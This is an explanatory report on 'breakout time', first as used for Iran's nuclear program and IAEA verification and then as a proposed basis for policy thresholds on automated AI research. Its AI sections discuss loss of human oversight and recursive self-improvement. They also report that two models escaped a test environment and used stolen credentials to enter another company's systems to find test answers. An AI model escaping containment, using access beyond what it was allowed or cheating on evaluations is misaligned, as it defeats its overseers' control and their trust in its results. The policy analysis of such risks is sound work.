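# Breakout time for automated AI research as a basis for policy thresholds

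## What does breakout time mean, for a bomb and for AI research?

In nuclear arms control, breakout time is the estimated time a state would need to produce enough fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear explosion) for one weapon, counted from the day it decides to break the limits on its program. The measure became widely known through the talks with Iran, which led in 2015 to a deal designed to keep that country's breakout time at a year or more. In September 2026, the essay *AI breakout time* applied the idea to artificial intelligence and proposed limits that would keep every developer some years away from gravely dangerous systems.

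### The nuclear measure

The usual end point of a breakout estimate is the significant quantity, an accounting unit of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programs. The IAEA defines it as the approximate amount of material for which one cannot rule out the possibility of making a nuclear explosive. For highly enriched uranium, the material at issue in Iran, that amount is 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

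The IAEA uses the significant quantity to plan its inspections, which must be frequent enough that nobody can divert that much material between two visits. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that commentators often mistake it for the minimum that a bomb requires. For plutonium, the IAEA uses 8 kilograms, while the US Department of Energy uses 4 because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, its inspectors would have to come about twice as often, and member states would have to pay for the extra visits. The end point of the nuclear clock is therefore partly a convention, and it persists partly because of budgets.

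Breakout time also ends well before a state has a usable weapon. After producing the material, the state would still have to build a device and fit it to a missile or some other means of delivery. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) cites former US officials who put this further work at about a year, and a leaked Israeli assessment that Iran would need six months to produce the material but about two years to build a bomb. There is still a case for measuring only the time needed to produce the material. That step is arguably the hardest and most resource-intensive, and the later work is easier to hide and harder to estimate.

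Breakout time measures a state's capacity, so a short one does not mean that the state wants a bomb. From May 2019 Iran exceeded the limits of the 2015 nuclear deal one after another and its breakout time shrank, yet the US State Department judged in 2020 that Iran had not decided to build a weapon.

In the strict sense, breakout is an open dash at sites that inspectors already know about. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, describes two less visible routes in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. In a sneakout, a state reaches the same end point wholly or partly at undeclared sites. In what Heinonen calls a creep-out, it stretches the permitted limits gradually, so that no single step looks like a violation serious enough to justify a crisis.

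Heinonen also states the idea that turns an estimate into a policy. A limit protects only if breakout takes longer than noticing it and acting on it:

breakout time > detection time + time needed to act

Detection time here is the time from the start of a violation to when another party learns of it. (The IAEA's glossary defines the term differently, as the time available for detection, and the agency uses it to plan how often inspectors visit.) The response window is the breakout time that remains after detection. Heinonen, writing as the negotiators neared agreement, expected the IAEA to notice an open violation within about two weeks. If Iran concealed the violation, tests and follow-up would take three months or more, and other governments would have only three or four months to act. A one-year breakout time is therefore worth much less than a year of warning, and how much less depends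 on the inspectors and on how fast governments can agree.

### What AI research consists of, and what it means to automate it

Most research at the leading AI companies is experimental. Owen (2024) interviewed researchers about their work and how far AI could take it over, in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) roughly follows that account and divides the work into four stages. First, researchers come up with ideas and decide which to test, such as a change to the training method or a guess about why a model misbehaves. Second, they design an experiment, which mostly means writing and debugging code and gathering data. Third, they run it. A small experiment may take a single command, but a large training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data, spreads over many machines, and staff have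 to watch for signs of failure and step in when needed. Fourth, they analyze the results, which suggest new ideas. Every round uses compute, meaning chips and data centers or the amount of calculation they do, and no company has enough to test all its staff's ideas.

These stages call for different abilities. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in July 2025. It distinguishes research engineers, who write code, fix bugs and keep experiments running, from research scientists, who form hypotheses, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get compute. In August 2026, IFP, a US think tank on innovation policy, made nearly the same distinction between software engineering and "research taste", the judgment of which experiments are worth trying. AI has so far been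 most useful for engineering, and much of the disagreement about the future concerns taste.

Automating AI research means handing parts of this work to AI systems, and it happens by degrees. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks at a leading AI company and rates each from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 3, it does large chunks of a task while a person directs it closely and makes the decisions. At 5, it does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement.

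Two broad stages of automation matter for a breakout clock. In partial automation, AI does much of the coding and experimental work, but people choose the directions and limit the pace. In substantial automation, AI does most AI research work, including much of the judgment, so people no longer set the pace. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a fair picture of the partial stage. Researchers there use coding agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, throughout the day and give them increasingly difficult work. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Very little of the agents' output is high-level planning.

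There is no agreed definition of either stage, or of AI R&D itself. Toner and colleagues define AI R&D as work that improves the capabilities of AI systems, including the design of better chips. Chan and colleagues include research on safety and security. People have mostly described the degree of automation with adverbs so vague that a company could dispute for months whether they applied to it. IFP considers what should follow if companies succeed in "substantially or fully" automating their research. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends safeguards for when AI agents "significantly" automate or accelerate AI development. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, covers models that can "materially accelerate or automate" it.

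Counting tasks would help only partly. As Epoch AI's researchers concede, one would still have to know which tasks AI must take over before progress speeds up sharply. Future systems may also do research in ways that no list of human tasks covers. The significant quantity is a convention too, but inspectors share one table of values and can weigh the material.

### Why AI that speeds up its own development causes concern

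A better AI model is a better research assistant, so it helps its developers build the next model sooner. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, predicted in 1964 that a machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". This feedback loop is now called recursive self-improvement, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for the stage at which an AI system can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. The company wrote in June 2026 that this stage had not arrived and was not inevitable, but that it could come before most institutions were ready.

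Toner and colleagues give two basic reasons for concern, and the workshop's participants endorsed both. The first is about control, because people follow less of the research as AI does more of it. Automated work would probably leave fewer results that humans can read and less time to read them. The second is that faster progress gives researchers, executives and lawmakers less time to notice a new danger and respond. Both problems could become serious out of public view, because companies use their newest models internally before they release them.

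Chan and colleagues treat the problem of control as a gap between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could widen this gap, because automated researchers produce more code, experiments and decisions to check, while a company may employ fewer people with the hands-on knowledge to check them. Automation could also narrow the gap, because AI systems leave extensive records of their work and a company can watch a software agent continuously, which no human employee would accept.

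IFP names three dangers. AI could gain skills in cyberattack or biology before the defenses against them are ready, models could escape their developers' control, and a company could gain outsized power because its internal systems are far ahead of everyone else's. IFP calls the evidence on all three limited. Loss of control is the least hypothetical. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to look for the answers to a test they were taking.

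Employees of rival companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, then signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that would make a deliberate slowdown possible, because a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less careful competitors. They did not ask any company to slow down. Scientific American reported that Anthropic had already said the world should have the option to slow or briefly pause frontier development. OpenAI wrote in September that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

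Scientists outside the companies had raised the matter earlier. In 2024 an international group that included winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, proposed as a red line that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* notes that the criteria for meaningful approval remained unclear. The FRONTIER Act, a US bill of July 2026, would require developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models.

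The feedback loop may turn out weaker than this implies. Some experts at the Georgetown workshop expected progress to level off once it ran into tasks that AI cannot do or a shortage of compute, and some observers see AI coding tools as a mundane advance, like the move from paper to spreadsheets. The workshop participants still broadly agreed that an explosive scenario was possible and justified preparation. Toner and colleagues also found that new data might not settle the dispute, since each camp can explain away the evidence that favors the other, which is a problem for anyone trying to estimate breakout time.

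### Four kinds of threshold

A threshold is a stated level at which a duty begins. The duty may be to report, add safeguards or stop. The level can refer to capability, speed of progress, compute or time remaining, and this choice determines what regulators have to measure.

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do. AI companies already use such thresholds in their frontier safety frameworks, the published policies that state which capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI's framework, for example, has a "critical" tier, and Nolan writes that the company has pledged to pause development at that tier until it has better controls. A common measure of capability is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The tests used to measure it mostly consist of tasks with clear instructions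 and checkable answers, and much research has neither.

A speed threshold triggers the duty when capabilities improve faster than a stated rate, whatever level they have reached. IFP raises this possibility. In its most worrying scenario, jumps as large as the one Anthropic's Claude Mythos brought in cybersecurity come every week or every day. A speed threshold directly addresses the fear of running out of time, but regulators would see the breach only after the acceleration had begun.

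Compute thresholds cap the number of chips one developer may hold, or the amount of computation used in one training run. Chips are physical objects, so inspectors can in principle count them. But compute is only one input to a model's capability. When researchers find more efficient methods, the same chips yield a more capable model, so a strict cap can become loose within a year.

The fourth kind is the breakout threshold. It sets a minimum time that a capable developer would need to get from what is allowed to a dangerous end point, and the duty begins when the estimate falls below that minimum. *AI breakout time* bases its argument for this threshold on the feedback loop. If each generation of models speeds up work on the next, the last part of the progress toward the end point takes less time than an equal amount of progress before it. A model could then be harmless in itself and still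 leave too little warning before the dangerous end point.

Time remaining is a forecast, so inspectors cannot measure it directly. The negotiators of the Iran deal therefore translated their one-year goal into limits on things inspectors could count, such as centrifuges and stocks of enriched uranium. An AI rule would need a similar translation, perhaps into limits on models and chips. It would also have to specify whose time it measures, since a developer with the best model and the most compute is closest to the dangerous end point. When a leader stops, its rivals keep advancing, so the leader will care about catch-up time, the time a trailing developer needs to reach the level at which the leader stopped. The response window for AI may therefore close when a violator gains a decisive lead, before anyone reaches the end point.

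It is unclear whether a threshold of this fourth kind could work for AI research, which has no inspectors and no agreed end point. The nuclear version had inspectors inside the plants and an end point measured in kilograms.

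## How is nuclear breakout time estimated, and how far can the estimates be trusted?

Analysts estimate breakout time from four inputs: the nuclear material a state already holds, the capacity of its plants to process it, assumptions about how well and how fast its engineers would work, and a fixed end point. For Iran, inspectors supplied most of the data on material and capacity until June 2025. Analysts make the assumptions themselves, and much of the disagreement over the results comes from differences in those assumptions.

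### How analysts build an estimate

Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to raise its share of uranium-235. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) names the main inputs to a breakout time estimate as the capacity of the enrichment plants and the amount and enrichment level of the uranium that goes into them.

The existing stock matters so much because some of the enrichment work has already been done. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), a US think tank, quotes two Princeton researchers who called low-enriched uranium "stored enrichment work". Most of that work comes early in the process, so a state that holds partly enriched uranium has a long head start. In a fact sheet for the Washington Institute, Olli Heinonen estimated that breakout in early 2015 would have taken Iran six to seven months starting from natural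 uranium, or three months using its enriched stock.

Enrichment capacity depends on the number of centrifuges and, according to the Arms Control Association, on their type, their efficiency and how the operator connects them. Inspectors can count the centrifuges at a declared plant, but analysts have to infer how well each one performs. For Iran's oldest model, analysts could draw on more than a decade of IAEA reports, and the US government reportedly ran some of the same centrifuges to test its assumptions. The newer models have no comparable public record, so estimates that include them are less precise.

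The estimates also depend on assumptions about the operator. Analysts must assume how quickly Iran could rearrange its centrifuges to enrich to higher levels, how many would break, how fast staff could install others, and how much material would be wasted. They also assume that the leadership has ordered a breakout and committed its whole declared program to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program* notes that the official estimates apparently cover only declared facilities. *Missing the point on Iran’s nuclear breakout time* (2015), from the conflict-prevention organization Crisis Group, adds that estimates usually assume a breakout would have none of the technical problems that had plagued the actual program.

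Breakout estimates usually take the IAEA's significant quantity as their end point. Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas, objected in 2015 that Iran might need less than that. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*, whose author had worked on an official US fact sheet about the earlier interim deal, replied that a state taking such a risk for its first weapon would want to be certain it worked, so it would not skimp on material.

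Most published estimates describe a worst case. The Institute for Science and International Security, run by former UN inspector David Albright, has published breakout estimates for Iran for many years. Its report *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero* (Albright and Burkhard, 2022) describes the results of the institute's method as credible worst-case times. A breakout time is therefore the soonest a state could have the material if nearly everything went well, and a real attempt would probably take longer.

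### Iran's breakout time from 2013 to 2025

The figures below all refer to enough material for one weapon.

| When | Whose estimate | Breakout time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the interim deal of November 2013 | US officials | 2 to 3 months | Congressional Research Service |
| During the talks on the final deal | John Kerry, US secretary of state | about 2 months | FPRI |
| Early 2015 | Olli Heinonen | 3 months | Washington Institute |
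| Under the 2015 deal | US government | at least 1 year | Congressional Research Service |
| June 2020 | Range of estimates | 3 to 6 months | Arms Control Association |
| March 2022 | A State Department official | as little as 1 week | Congressional Research Service |
| June 2022 | Institute for Science and International Security | zero | Albright and Burkhard |
| May 2025 | US Defense Intelligence Agency | probably less than 1 week | Congressional Research Service |

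Changes in Iran's stock of enriched uranium and its centrifuges explain most of the change in the estimates. Under the interim deal Iran diluted or converted its most highly enriched uranium, and the 2015 deal then capped both the stock and the number of centrifuges in use. These measures brought the estimated breakout time to a year. Dan Coats, President Trump's director of national intelligence, still gave a similar figure in January 2019, eight months after Trump had announced that the United States was leaving the deal. The limits were due to start expiring in January 2026, and the breakout time would have shrunk from then on even if Iran had kept every term.

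Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. In April 2021 it started enriching to 60%, which leaves relatively little work to reach the 90% typical of weapons. By then, according to State Department officials, returning to the deal would no longer have restored the full year of breakout time, because Iran's engineers had learned to run better machines. *Iran’s Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, made the same point about the experience of enriching to 60%. Iran could have shipped the uranium abroad and dismantled its machines, but its engineers would have kept what they had learned. A limit on stocks and machines therefore adds less breakout time when it is reimposed.

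### Why the same inspection reports yield different figures

Iran's published breakout time fell from a week to zero between March and June 2022, but the two figures use different end points. For the June figure, Albright and Burkhard counted uranium enriched to 60% as enough for a nuclear explosive. They estimated that Iran would have needed a few more weeks to enrich it to 90%, the level most estimates require. In September 2023 their institute published a figure of 12 days, which *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days* (Bernard, 2023) reported as a fall. Because 12 days is longer than zero, that description makes sense only if the institute had gone back to the 90% end point.

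Assumptions about how the operator would use the stock have a similar effect. Before the interim deal, US officials spoke of two to three months, while Albright's institute published a figure of 1 to 1.6 months. International Business Times' *Iran can Make Uranium for Nuclear Bomb in Just One Month* explained that the shorter figure assumed ideal conditions, with Iran able to use all of its most highly enriched uranium.

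The dispute over the one-year goal was partly about inputs. Before the deal was final, Heinonen estimated that it would leave Iran with a breakout time of seven to eight months, and said it was important to know what parameters Washington had used to get a year. He was relying on press accounts of the terms, and the final deal allowed fewer machines and less enriched uranium than he had assumed. Brookings, which defended the official figure, assumed about the same performance per machine as Heinonen, so their assumptions were closer than their results suggest. The gap between Heinonen and Albright's institute is harder to explain. According to FPRI, the institute had calculated a year for nearly the same number of machines and the same stock of enriched uranium. Heinonen had assumed that every machine performed as well as the newest version of its type, which probably explains much of the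 difference.

Analysts disagreed more sharply about the thousands of spare centrifuges that the deal would let Iran keep in storage. Kuperman found it laughable that Iran would leave them there during a breakout. Brookings agreed that Iran would want to use them but argued that installing and balancing them takes a long time. It added that even in its two fastest years Iran had not installed as many as it would now have in storage, and that inspectors could hardly miss an attempt. FPRI was less confident in this delay. It noted that North Korea had reversed similar measures faster than expected, and that Albright's institute had been unable to think of a way to disable the centrifuges that would take more than six months to undo. FPRI also cited Heinonen's warning that Iran might have thousands of undeclared centrifuges. Inspection reports could not settle how quickly Iran would be able to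 install the stored centrifuges in the future, or whether it had others at sites that inspectors did not visit.

Governments have also disagreed about breakout time. Crisis Group reported in 2015 that even the countries negotiating with Iran calculated different times from the same numbers. According to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*, American and Israeli intelligence both expected, just before the strikes of June 2025, that Iran could produce enough material for a bomb quickly, and the US estimate was one to two weeks. They disagreed about how long Iran would then need to build a weapon. US analysts expected a deliverable weapon to take at least three more months, while Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, thought Iran could build a crude device in 15 days.

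Before the strikes, rival estimates of the same situation were mostly within a factor of two or three of each other, apart from the 2022 estimate of zero. Estimates this close can distinguish a program that needs a week to produce enough material for a bomb from one that needs a year, which was the difference that mattered most between 2015 and 2025, but they cannot distinguish eight months from twelve. Whether a rule set at exactly one year took effect would therefore depend on whose assumptions the parties had agreed to use.

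### What the measure leaves out

Much of the criticism of breakout time dates from 2015 and came from people who disagreed about the Iran nuclear deal. FPRI thought the deal was bad and called Kerry's promise of a one-year breakout time "all but meaningless". Brookings defended the deal, and Crisis Group thought Congress was about to judge it by the wrong number.

All of them objected that breakout time leaves out the work of turning the fuel into a weapon. Crisis Group put that work at 6 to 18 months, and the public often overlooks it. Bernard's headline gave 12 days as the time to a nuclear weapon, but the article was about producing the fuel for one. The Arms Control Association warns that this confusion makes the danger look more immediate than it is.

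Breakout time covers only producing the material for a weapon, not the rest of the work, so the shorter it is, the worse it is as an estimate of when a weapon would exist. When the negotiators concluded the deal, US intelligence thought that Iran would need a year for the rest of the work and could do it while producing the material. Producing the material would also have taken about a year, so the breakout time was a fair estimate of the time to a weapon. By 2022 the material would have taken only about a week, but a State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that the rest would still take approximately a year. General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking US officer, spoke of "several months" in 2023 but did not explain his assumptions.

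A single weapon is also an odd goal. Brookings argued that a state with one crude device would invite attack and have nothing left to retaliate with. A new nuclear state would probably also want to test its design, and the test could fail. FPRI therefore distinguished the nominal breakout time, for one weapon's worth of material, from an effective breakout time, for enough material to be reasonably sure of a usable weapon. Crisis Group estimated that a second weapon's worth would double the breakout time and that a small arsenal would multiply it.

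This objection was strong while Iran's stock was small, but it weakened as the stock grew. Albright and Burkhard estimated that by June 2022 Iran could have had enough material for a second weapon within a month and for five within six months. In November 2024 the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that the stock, if enriched further, would be enough for more than a dozen weapons. By then it made little practical difference whether breakout time was measured to one weapon's worth of material or to two.

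The assumption that Iran would use its declared sites has proved less reliable. The US government long thought Iran was more likely to produce the material in secret. Crisis Group noted that virtually every country that had sought nuclear weapons in the previous three decades had tried to do so covertly. It also noted that Iran had built both of its enrichment plants secretly and declared them only after Western intelligence services exposed them. Heinonen recalled that the Russian centrifuge program had escaped detection for years, and that nobody had immediately noticed those of Iraq and Libya. FPRI added that an open breakout would probably be disrupted, because Iran's main plant was vulnerable to air strikes.

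Defenders of the measure can reply that nobody has to rely on it alone. Before and after the deal took effect, US and IAEA officials said they were confident of detecting a breakout attempt at declared or secret sites, and neither the US nor the IAEA has publicly described evidence of secret production. Brookings also argued that a small declared program makes a hidden one easier to find. If Iran had a large legitimate industry making centrifuges, illicit purchases and shipments would be hidden among legal ones. Brookings therefore opposed Kuperman's demand that Iran destroy its spare centrifuges, because Iran would then have asked for factories to replace those that broke. These are good arguments for inspections and for limits on the declared program, but a one-year breakout time is still not an estimate of how long a secret effort would take.

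Analysts also questioned what a longer breakout time is for. Jon Wolfsthal, who served on President Obama's National Security Council, wrote that a year was meant to leave enough time for an international response. Crisis Group answered that the United States could launch air strikes within days, and so saw little practical difference between 6, 12 and 24 months. FPRI agreed that a few weeks would be enough for bombing, and asked why anyone expected diplomacy to succeed with a government that was already racing for a bomb. The best reply is Albright's, which FPRI quotes, that military action would be the only response available if breakout time were short. A longer breakout time keeps other responses possible, though they have never been tested during a dash for a bomb.

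Crisis Group pointed out in 2015 that Iran's breakout time had been under six months for four years without a dash for a weapon. From 2022 the time was about a week, and US intelligence still judged in 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon. The Arms Control Association had warned in 2020 that focusing on breakout creates the impression that others must stop a state before it has a significant quantity, and that governments might use this to justify an attack. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) reports that neither had presented intelligence that Iran had decided to build a weapon. It is hard to know how much the short breakout time influenced the decision to attack.

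A breakout time given in weeks or months looks more exact than it is. Crisis Group wrote that breakout time is "estimated rather than calculated". The one-year goal was also partly political. Gary Samore, Obama's former coordinator for arms control, said that the administration needed that figure to sell the deal to Congress and allies. The April 2026 version of the Congressional Research Service's briefing quotes a 2021 email in which a State Department official wrote that the timeline had helped in "selling it politically" and had become a political yardstick for the deal's merits.

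### A yardstick that needs inspectors

The same official also said the breakout concept was useful for quantifying US goals and structuring the enrichment talks. The Brookings author had reservations about it but valued it for allowing quick comparisons between scenarios. This is probably its best use. If an analyst overestimates the performance of Iran's centrifuges by a fifth, the estimates with and without a deal will both be too short, but the analyst will still see which is longer and roughly by how much. The measure also let opponents such as Kuperman, Heinonen and the Brookings author each name the assumption they disputed, which is harder to do in most arguments about a rival's intentions.

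Worst-case estimates include a margin of safety because they assume that engineers do everything right the first time, which rarely happens. But if the state has machines or material that inspectors have never seen, breakout can still take less time than estimated, even if the engineers make mistakes.

Analysts could use inspectors' data to keep the estimates current. The Arms Control Association based its range for June 2020 on the IAEA's report of that month, and Albright's institute used later reports in the same way. Inspectors began to get less data in February 2021, when Iran ended the additional monitoring required by the deal, and the IAEA lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making. The agency still had regular access to the two main enrichment plants until the strikes, as the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* notes, and it reported no diversion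 of enriched uranium there.

After the strikes of June 2025, estimates of their effect on Iran's nuclear program varied widely. Davenport collected the early ones. In a classified report, the US Defense Intelligence Agency assessed that the attack had set the program back by perhaps a few months. The Pentagon soon said one to two years, and Israel's atomic energy commission said "many years". Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could resume enrichment within months. Grossi was estimating when enrichment could restart, and the others were estimating how much time Iran had lost, so these are not competing estimates of breakout time.

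CSIS suggested that the assessments differed because the analysts had different sources and assumptions. Israel reportedly had agents on the ground, while the Americans and the IAEA may have relied more on satellite images and seismic data. Israeli analysts seemed to assume that Iran would abandon the damaged plants and start elsewhere, while American analysts seemed to assume that it would repair them. CSIS also gave two possible breakout times, though it called any such estimate highly speculative. If Iran could still get at its whole stock of enriched uranium, it might need one to three months. If the strikes had destroyed or buried the more highly enriched part, it would need at least six to twelve months. Both scenarios assumed that Iran had thousands of undeclared centrifuges, so the difference between them came from the stock alone, and it was larger than the differences caused by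 earlier disagreements over how well the centrifuges worked.

In September 2025, Albright's institute saw "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at the bombed plants, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). This view of the damage is narrower because it covers only three known sites and leaves open what Iran could do elsewhere.

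The United States and Israel attacked Iran again from February 28, 2026 until a truce in April, mostly hitting conventional military targets. Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say* (2026) reported in May that US intelligence had not changed its estimate since the previous summer. It still estimated that Iran would need about nine months to a year to build a weapon, compared with three to six months before the 2025 strikes. Both figures include producing the material and building the weapon, so they are not comparable with the May 2025 estimate of a week or less, which covers only producing the material. Comparing them would make the 2025 strikes appear to have multiplied the breakout time many times over, but the agencies estimated that the strikes added roughly half a year to the longer task.

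Albright's institute put more weight on the damage. *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) reports that in the same month the institute described a major setback to Iran's ability to develop a weapon. Albright told reporters that Israel's killing of leading scientists had made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. "Knowledge can't be bombed," he said, "but know-how certainly can be destroyed." Eric Brewer, who once led US intelligence assessments of the program, stressed the nuclear material instead, because as far as anyone knew Iran still had all of it. The two experts were assessing different parts of the estimate, neither of which could be inspected.

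The Congressional Research Service's briefing, updated in October 2026, gives no official breakout time more recent than that of May 2025 and describes the program's status as unclear. US and Iranian officials have said that Iran has not resumed enrichment, but the IAEA wrote in February that it could not verify this (Associated Press, 2026). Its latest estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, about 440 kilograms, is for June 13, 2025, the day the bombing began. The agency cannot establish the stock's current size, form or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

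Production capacity has become just as uncertain. On June 12, 2025, Iran declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing prevented them. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported in November that the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

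## How was verification built around a one-year breakout time?

A one-year breakout time protects other countries only if, within that year, they can detect a violation, judge whether it matters, decide on a response and carry it out. The 2015 deal with Iran had provisions for each of these steps. US officials had already used the same reasoning for missile treaties with the Soviet Union, and the IAEA uses a version of it to decide how often to inspect a nuclear plant.

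### Detect, judge, decide, act

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States has considered a treaty effectively verifiable if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. It has not insisted on being able to detect all cheating. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988) gives the same purpose for verifying the INF Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles.

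To meet this standard, a government must have information, judge what it means, and have a countermeasure that works in time. The United States and Russia have collected most of the information with their own satellites and other surveillance equipment. Since the 1980s their treaties have added exchanges of data, notifications and on-site inspections, so that each side can check what the other declares.

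Even with good information, governments must still judge whether a violation matters. In 1983 US satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far inland. The 1972 ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country's territory. The physicist David Hafemeister considers the radar a clear violation with no military significance. Conversely, small steps that are each arguably legal can add up to a serious threat.

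Imperfect information can be good enough to verify a treaty. START, signed in 1991, cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 1992 that intelligence officials had told the Senate that monitoring the treaty would be "problematic" in some areas, but that they still judged it effectively verifiable. That judgment makes sense because each country had thousands of warheads, so a few hidden missiles would have changed little. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1990) set out the monitoring measures that Congress would have to weigh in reaching its own view.

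The quality of monitoring a treaty needs also depends on what a violator could do next. In *A Network Methodology For Evaluation Of Treaty Verification Options*, a report from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, Edmunds and Strait (1989) wanted the government to evaluate verification together with the total Soviet breakout potential. In that setting, breakout meant a rapid expansion of forces beyond the treaty's limits. If a country can expand its forces quickly, the other side has to detect the violation sooner.

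Both the judgment and the response were harder with Iran than with the Soviet Union. A single Iranian weapon would matter a great deal, so less undetected cheating was tolerable. The United States could have offset Soviet cheating by changing its own forces, but any strong response to Iran short of war depended on other governments joining in sanctions.

Even with good data, the parties could disagree about whether Iran had broken a rule. The 2013 interim deal limited Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium gas to about 7.5 tonnes. Heinonen observed in the Washington Institute's fact sheet that no IAEA report since then had shown the stock below the limit, and cited this as an example of creep-out. Brookings acknowledged that Iran had exceeded the limit at various times, but pointed out that it had brought the stock down by each deadline. Whether Iran had violated the deal therefore depended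 on whether the limit applied every day or only on certain dates.

Deciding how to respond to a violation also takes time. The IAEA cannot impose sanctions, but it reports to a board of 35 member states, which can refer a case to the UN Security Council. Heinonen estimated that the board would need one or two weeks to act on an open violation, but warned that Iran could drag out a dispute about the meaning of the terms for many months.

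### How often inspectors need to come

Under the IAEA's standard agreement for states without nuclear weapons, inspections should provide "timely detection" if a state diverts a significant quantity of material, and the risk of early detection should deter diversion. The agreement does not specify how soon detection must occur to be timely. An expert advisory group proposed figures in 1977, and the agency accepted them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005).

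The resulting timeliness goals depend on how close the material is to being usable in a weapon. Direct-use material, such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, needs no further enrichment. Irradiated material has been in a reactor, and its radioactivity makes it harder to process.

| Material | Examples | Goal for detecting diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-use, not irradiated | Separated plutonium, highly enriched uranium | 1 month |
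| Direct-use, irradiated | Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 3 months |
| Indirect-use | Low-enriched and natural uranium | 1 year |

These goals roughly follow the agency's estimates of how long a state would need to convert each material for use in a weapon. The IAEA's glossary gives days or weeks for the materials in the first row, one to three months for those in the second, and three to twelve months for those in the third. The estimates are cautious, because they assume that the state has already prepared everything else. They also don't depend on a judgment about the state's intent, and neither does the agency's mapping of the routes by which a state could acquire a significant quantity.

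Inspectors have to look for two patterns. A state might remove a significant quantity at once, which frequent checks between the main inspections can reveal. It might also remove small amounts over a long period, which inspectors can detect by comparing the plant's records with their own measurements, usually over a year. FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, notes that the agency in practice puts more weight on this longer comparison. It adds that failure to meet an inspection goal is not in itself evidence of diversion. The failure may mean only that the agency cannot say whether any material is missing.

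Cochran wrote that tight budgets and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than the goals implied. The IAEA also accepts longer intervals between inspections in countries where it has concluded that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It can reach that conclusion only in countries that have the additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. The agency introduced the protocol in 1997, after inspectors discovered undeclared nuclear work in countries that already had full inspection agreements.

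Cochran thought the one-month goal was too long because, by a cautious estimate, a state with unirradiated direct-use material would need less time than that. He also thought it was too short for diplomats to stop the state, since the agency's staff would not even have time to prepare a report for the board and get it to the Security Council.

If Cochran was right, more frequent inspections cannot provide enough time for diplomacy once a state has a large stock of direct-use material, so the state has to hold less of it or none. Ordinary inspection agreements oblige a state to declare its material and keep it in peaceful use, but they do not cap the amount or the enrichment level. The negotiators of the 2015 deal added such caps.

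### What the 2015 deal combined

Iran concluded the deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. The UN Security Council endorsed it in Resolution 2231. The table lists the main provisions that affected breakout time, detection and response.

| Provision | Purpose | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| At most 300 kg of enriched uranium gas or its equivalent, enriched to no more than 3.67% | Lengthen breakout | 15 years |
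| At most 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium, all of the oldest type | Lengthen breakout | 10 years |
| No separation of plutonium from spent fuel | Block the plutonium route | 15 years |
| Inspectors' access to the Natanz enrichment plant, daily if they ask | Detect breakout | 15 years |
| Surveillance of the production of key centrifuge parts | Detect sneakout | 20 years |
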